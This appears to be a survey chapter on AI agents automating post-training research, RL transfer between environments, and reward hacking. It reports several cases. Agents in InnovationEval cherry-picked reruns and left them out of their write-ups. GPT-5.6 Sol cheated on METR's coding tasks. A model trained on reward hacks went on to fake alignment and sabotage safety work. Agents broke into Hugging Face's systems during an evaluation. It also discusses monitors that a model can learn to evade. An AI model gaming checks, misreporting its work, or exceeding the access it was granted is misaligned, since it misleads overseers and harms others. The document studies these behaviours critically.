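A reliable post-training recipe should work for anyone who follows it, including an AI agent, so several groups have asked agents to post-train a model themselves. If agents could do this whenever asked, developers could get further gains with little human work.

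*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to turn base models into useful assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 23.2%, according to Stash's *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, a set of notes on conference papers. The best agent six months earlier scored 9.9%. Versions post-trained by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

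According to Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench*, the untrained base models scored 7.5%, so Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap. Much of that gain was easy to get, because the base models often failed by putting their answers in the wrong format, which a little SFT corrects. The agents had far less compute than the companies they were competing with, yet they beat the official versions on some narrow tasks. However, the tests flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for possible contamination with test data.

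Agents do better when they can try many ideas and measure each one. Stash's notes also cover *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, in which a program ran the ideas that a model proposed and developed the successful ones further. The search found a better way to run GRPO than human experts had. Training the proposing model with RL worked less well, because its proposals became much more alike. Versions of two stock solutions made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 later. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in mathematics, but it is a more serious problem here because research depends on ideas that nobody has tried.

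### InnovationEval

Tuning a known method is easier than inventing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a post-training method as good as one people recently devised. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Unlike in ordinary distillation, the model is its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes.

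Epoch AI chose SDPO because the two agents it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had finished training without seeing the paper. Each agent received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method as a baseline. It had to think of a new technique, write the code, run the experiments, interpret them and try again, with no access to the internet. Epoch AI then expressed the improvement over the baseline as a share of the improvement that SDPO had achieved:

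$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the share dropped to 15%. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

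The stricter figure is more useful to a developer, who pays for GPU time. A method that learns more from each step but takes twice as long per step may do worse than a baseline given the same time. Which method performs better can also depend on when the comparison stops, as it did for the longer responses and larger batches in Khatri and colleagues' study.

Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this deliberate cheating or confusion, though both agents' transcripts show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores.

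The inflation from such a search is easy to estimate. Suppose a method has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, about what Zheng, Chambon and colleagues found for their smaller programming model. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of $n$ runs will on average exceed the true score by:

| Runs | Average excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
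| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

Testing several checkpoints from each run gives more chances for a lucky score. Retraining the chosen version with new seeds would expose the problem, because a useless method's advantage would, on average, disappear.

The weak results that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-scored suggest that people select their best runs too. An agent can do this faster and on a larger scale, and Owen and Bye had to check every result. The time this checking takes matters if agents are meant to save researchers time.

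Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by reconstructing part of SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the published result, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. Alternatively, SDPO's gain may depend on details that are hard to recover from a paper, in which case human researchers would also find it difficult to reproduce.

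InnovationEval is a hard test of invention because it measures agents against SDPO, an idea that succeeded, and most ideas researchers try fail. A competent person with 3,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what Khatri and colleagues used for one standard run, might also fail to match it. The 15% shows that these agents can't yet produce such a gain on demand, but without a human comparison on the same budget, it doesn't show how far they lag behind a typical researcher. Owen and Bye call the results early and say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

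### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own figures cover a much wider range of work, but outsiders can't check them. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise doesn't measure the models' improvement alone.

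Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from iXBT's article. The low score for environments matters most for post-training, because each new kind of task needs an environment before RL can start. People still have to do much of the work if agents can monitor a training run but can't reliably build the environments it uses.

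Agents were less reliable than benchmarks had suggested. Naam analyzed OpenAI's earlier report, which covered January to July. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had the same success rate on tasks of about three hours. That is 12 times as long, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones, which probably explains part of the difference.

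OpenAI also asked its staff who had supplied the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to iXBT, post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of them, though models had helped implement them. Pre-training researchers described some joint work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. These answers agree with InnovationEval, where agents did worst at finding a new post-training method. They are also compatible with OpenAI's claim, reported by InfoCity, that earlier models played a substantial part in training GPT-6 Astra, if that part was mostly implementation.

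These are people's judgements of their own contributions, made from memory, and it may be unclear who came up with an idea that emerged from hundreds of agent-run experiments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

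In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. Agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each working day. However, OpenAI's capability index was rising only slightly faster than Epoch AI's longer trend. Some of the benefit may not have reached released models yet, and a shortage of compute can hold back research however many agents are available. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same limit, with researchers spending more of their time on the steps that are hard to automate as agents take over other steps.

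## Transfer to untrained tasks and gaming of rewards

Agents can't yet reliably build training environments, so how much work people must do depends on how well gains transfer from one kind of task to another. The value of each environment also depends on whether its rewards measure the ability the developer wants.

### New problems of the same kind

Some RL gains failed to carry over even to new problems of the same kind, as with the drop on AIME 2025. For small enough changes to a model, though, there is now a mathematical guarantee. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, consider an update that fits into $C$ bits, after training on $m$ problems. If many attempts go into the training accuracy for each problem, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

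$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The guarantee works because a small update cannot store thousands of answers. With 10,000 problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the subtracted term is about 6 percentage points for a 100-bit update and 19 for a 1,000-bit update.

An ordinary LoRA update is far too large for this, so Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a model with RL in the usual way and distilled it into a student with a tiny update. The student kept 84 to 97% of the performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's by 9 to 51%. The guarantee covers only problems from the same source as the training problems, so a developer still has to test the model on problems from other sources.

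Gains also carry over from easy to hard tasks within one environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then tested each trained model in environments it was not trained in. Besides WebShop, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in points.

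| RL training | Gain in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Transfer between some pairs of environments was much better or worse than average. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both tasks require good search queries. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on that list.

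Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found larger losses in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time, with three seeds each. RL on WebShop cut the success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. RL on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, cut the success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. RL can therefore cause forgetting on other tasks, as SFT did in the mathematics experiments.

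Part of the WebShop loss may have occurred because the model had only just learned the task. It almost never succeeded on WebShop until the team gave it 20 steps of RL there, shortly before the Sokoban training. Xi and colleagues trained their model on WebShop until it stopped improving, and further RL on TextCraft left its WebShop score practically unchanged (86.5 before, 86.3 after). Thorough training may make a skill more durable, but the two teams also used different model families.

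Liu and colleagues found that performance on other tasks fell less after training in environments that show the agent a lot of information and require long plans. Realism seemed to matter less, since training on abstract Sokoban reduced performance on other tasks less than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Four environments are too few to establish the pattern, so the team tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training. With this change, the WebShop success rate after Sokoban training was 24.8% instead of 15.0%, still well below the rate before training.

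An SFT stage that included WebShop examples protected WebShop performance better, and Sokoban training then lowered the WebShop rate only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the SFT stage contained no Sokoban examples, and it made Sokoban performance more fragile. RL on WebShop lowered Sokoban performance from 14.1% to 9.0% when it followed the SFT stage, but left it unchanged when there was no SFT stage.

Experiments with images also show limited transfer. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on one game led to small gains and some losses on other games. *TRON* (2026), which provides 520 generated visual environments, found that training carried over better between tasks that need the same ability than between tasks that look alike.

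Transfer was much stronger in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where the model had to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. RL on command-line data alone raised the model's score on that kind of data from 32.8 to 47.0 and its scores on three other kinds by 5.0 to 11.8 points. The paper attributes the transfer to general knowledge of how environments behave. However, the gains appeared within ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training on this task, so they may come partly from learning what a good prediction looks like.

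The kind of reward also affects transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared RLVR and RLHF using the same optimiser and number of prompts. RLHF on open-ended prompts improved conversation and produced large gains in reasoning and coding. RLVR improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those of RLHF. Training with RL does not always harm other abilities. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), RL for one application area left scores on five benchmarks outside that area stable or slightly higher.

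These results qualify the claim in the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The evidence for that claim comes from tests that changed the rules or appearance of a task, not from tests on new tasks.

### Faraday

The most ambitious positive result comes from Faraday, an agent that the company Inherent trained to replicate research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks from 100 papers by removing one results figure at a time. The agent gets the rest of the paper, one hour and a seventh of a GPU, and has to run the experiment, scaled down if necessary, to produce the missing figure. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

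Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that delegates programming to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No simple program can check a replication, so a second GPT-5.5 agent inspected each attempt and graded it against criteria that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had written for that task. The team trained Faraday on these grades with a version of GRPO.

Before RL, the same model with the same tools did worse than every other agent in the comparison. After RL, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone, on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, it led Claude by an average of 6% and GPT-5.5 by 8%. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds hardly narrowed the gap, so better instructions alone did not produce the gain.

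The test tasks cover new subjects but have the same form as the training tasks. The grader is also the same, so some of Faraday's lead may come from learning what this grader scores highly. The grader's agreement with human experts was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation between rankings and 1 means identical rankings. Agreement between two experts was 0.30. The team picked tasks on which automatic graders disagreed, so these figures probably understate typical agreement.

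Experts also reviewed 41 cases in which the grader put Faraday far ahead, and they ranked it above both rivals in 29. Random rankings would put it first in about 14. This suggests that the grader was often right about Faraday's best work. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

### The bet on many environments

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes the laboratories are betting mainly that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general skills, such as working on a vague task for weeks despite errors. Such training is very inefficient, but a developer does it once and can use the result across billions of sessions. A model with a long enough context window might then learn a new job within a session, as an employee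 does over several months.

*TRON* argues more modestly for variety: because nobody can predict which abilities a future task will need, a broad collection of environments is more likely to cover them. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) attributes the transfer it observed to the quality, variety and realism of its simulated professional work, though the Sokoban results cast some doubt on whether realism is necessary.

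Patel doubts that checkable tasks are enough. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a software project, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's real website. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use has improved more slowly than coding, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. He also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good training data with images.

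Developers can build copies of websites with a lot of labour, but they can't copy an election, a court case or a new business. An attempt in one of these settings may take months or years, and nobody can run it again with one decision changed. GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem, so a model trained with it could learn nothing from a single unrepeatable attempt.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds that the gains depend on large amounts of expert data for particular tasks. RL needs the model to have some initial chance of success, so developers pay specialists to write examples and grading criteria. He cites job advertisements for work as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which he thinks suggests that data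 drives progress, because competitors can distil data from a public model but can't copy unpublished training methods.

This evidence shows that developers buy specialised data, not that they need it. For a common task, the data may be worth buying even if the model would have learned most of the skill from other tasks. Faraday is a partial counterexample, because AI models generated its tasks and grading criteria, and the 20 outside experts only helped check the grader. But Faraday relied on GPT-5.5, so it benefited from whatever expert data OpenAI had used. Its one-hour tasks are also easy to repeat, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn from experience that nobody can repeat.

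Patel also suspects that training on short tasks does not prepare a model well for long ones. Falck and colleagues tried eight larger replications with budgets of up to eight hours and eight GPUs, and Faraday beat Claude on five, which is weak evidence of transfer to longer work.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI also told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". Limited transfer is good for his business because customers then need more environments. He also sees models diverging as some laboratories concentrate on coding and others on business or consumer tasks. Weak transfer would produce this divergence, but so could laboratories choosing to serve different customers. Patel accepts that models trained on common office tasks could be very valuable even without much transfer.

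### What environments cost

For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Demand is growing for business tasks, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, and suppliers find it hard to expand without losing quality. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

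Mercor, another supplier, seems to be growing very quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer puts its annualised revenue at $2 billion, up from $1 billion about four months earlier. These figures come from an investor's remark in conversation rather than a published account, and they don't separate environments from Mercor's other business.

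Training on a task can also be expensive. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. At that rate, a million tasks would cost $2.4 billion in compute.

The estimate is probably too high for some training recipes. Mechanize attributes the group of 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, but the R1 paper gives a group size of 16, which would lower the cost per task to $600. The figure of 500,000 tokens is an extrapolation, and Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for better ones. At either price, a badly made task can waste hundreds of dollars of compute, so Mechanize's main point still holds.

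Software can make some environments cheaply. *TRON* generates new problems on demand, and Falck and colleagues automated most of their task creation. Developers can also share environments, and AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk describes an open hub with hundreds of them. But these methods suit puzzles, code and published papers better than work inside a company's own systems.

### How a score can rise without the ability

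Each new environment needs a checker, which models may find ways to exploit. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward gaming, also called reward hacking, as a top concern.

Suppose a grader gives sound answers an average score of 0.7, marking them down for brevity. It gives 1.0 to padded answers that mention every grading criterion but are wrong, and 0 to everything else. Before training, the model writes a sound answer 40% of the time and a padded one 1% of the time. The reweighting formula gives the following results for ideal training, where a lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point.

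| Training | Average score | Sound answers | Padded wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 40% | 1% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.70 | 86% | 10% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.80 | 67% | 33% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.97 | 9% | 91% |

The score keeps rising, but the share of sound answers more than doubles and then falls sharply. A developer who looked only at the score would choose the worst of the trained models. The numbers are invented, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stronger optimisation and more capable models widened the gap between the reward and the intended goal.

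Researchers usually can't measure that gap for each attempt because they have no perfect checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks that a program can grade exactly. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against checkers that each had one deliberate flaw, while an exact checker scored every attempt without influencing the training. Training with one overly generous checker led to a lower true reward than training on exact rewards in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. Another generous checker did even more harm.

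The gaming was therefore repeatable. The model had learned to pad its answers, and it kept doing so on tasks outside the synthetic set, where the padding did not show up in an overall accuracy score.

Where no exact checker exists, researchers can compare graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) regrades the trained model's responses with three frontier models from different companies, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. If the training grader scores the responses much higher than this panel does, the model has probably learned to exploit the training grader. The method misses answers that fool all the graders.

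### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

Gaming can also make a frontier model's ability almost impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure. The table shows how Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate changes with how METR counts these attempts.

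| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

According to R&D World, the 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks. The highest estimate is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

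Each choice makes a different assumption about what Sol would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, counting it as success assumes that it could, and leaving those attempts out assumes that the rest are a fair sample of its ability. Reanalysing the data can't show which assumption is right, because Sol didn't try to do the task honestly in those attempts.

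The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, a difference of 4.6 doublings. By the rule of thumb Naam cites, this corresponds to about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at the lowest estimate, but far ahead of both at the highest. METR tested Sol only after training, so the results don't show whether RL taught it to cheat.

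### Side effects and pauses

Learning to exploit tests can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In some tests, it pretended to share its developers' goals or sabotaged work on AI safety.

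The study shows that a reward flaw can do more harm than inflating a score. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team had supplied the information about cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) looked for the same effect outside a company's production environments and, as the title *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* indicates, found some of it. They released their code, data and models, so others can check the result.

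Misbehaviour can also interrupt training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI then paused RL on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

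These pauses were short, and neither company has said how much improvement it lost. The pauses show that a developer can have the compute and a working recipe and still be unable to continue safely. The riskiest environments may also be the hardest to replace, if they train skills that safer tasks don't.

### Repairing rewards

The most direct repair is to find the loophole and fix the checker. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, this takes many rounds because models find new ways to game it. Developers can also add a second grader that judges whether a response does what the user asked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that running another model throughout training takes extra memory and computation. The second grader may also have weaknesses.

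Another method is to limit how far training can move the model. In the example with padded answers, stopping at $\beta = 0.2$ would have avoided most of the damage. But a developer needs to know the true success rate to choose that value, and the flawed grader doesn't measure it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also describes monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating or measure how much reasoning it needs to pass the checker. Developers can filter out the responses a monitor flags before fine-tuning. If they instead penalise the model for those responses, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the model may learn to evade it.

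Anthropic's study tested a different remedy, called inoculation prompting. This method words the training instructions so that they don't link cheating to wider misbehaviour, for instance by telling the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. It reduced the harmful side effects, but the model cheated as often as before, so its score was no better a measure of its ability.

Falck and colleagues suggest that grading a whole attempt afterwards gives a model a less fixed target than a test written in advance. They found that Faraday took fewer shortcuts than its rivals in the cases they examined, but they had chosen those cases because Faraday had a large lead in them. They say it is not yet known whether the approach reduces gaming at a larger scale.

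There is little public evidence that any of these repairs works reliably in frontier training. GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests that whatever OpenAI had tried by June 2026 was not enough. A separate checker that never affects training can at least show when the true score stops rising, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. But each kind of task needs its own checker, and no exact one exists for open-ended work.
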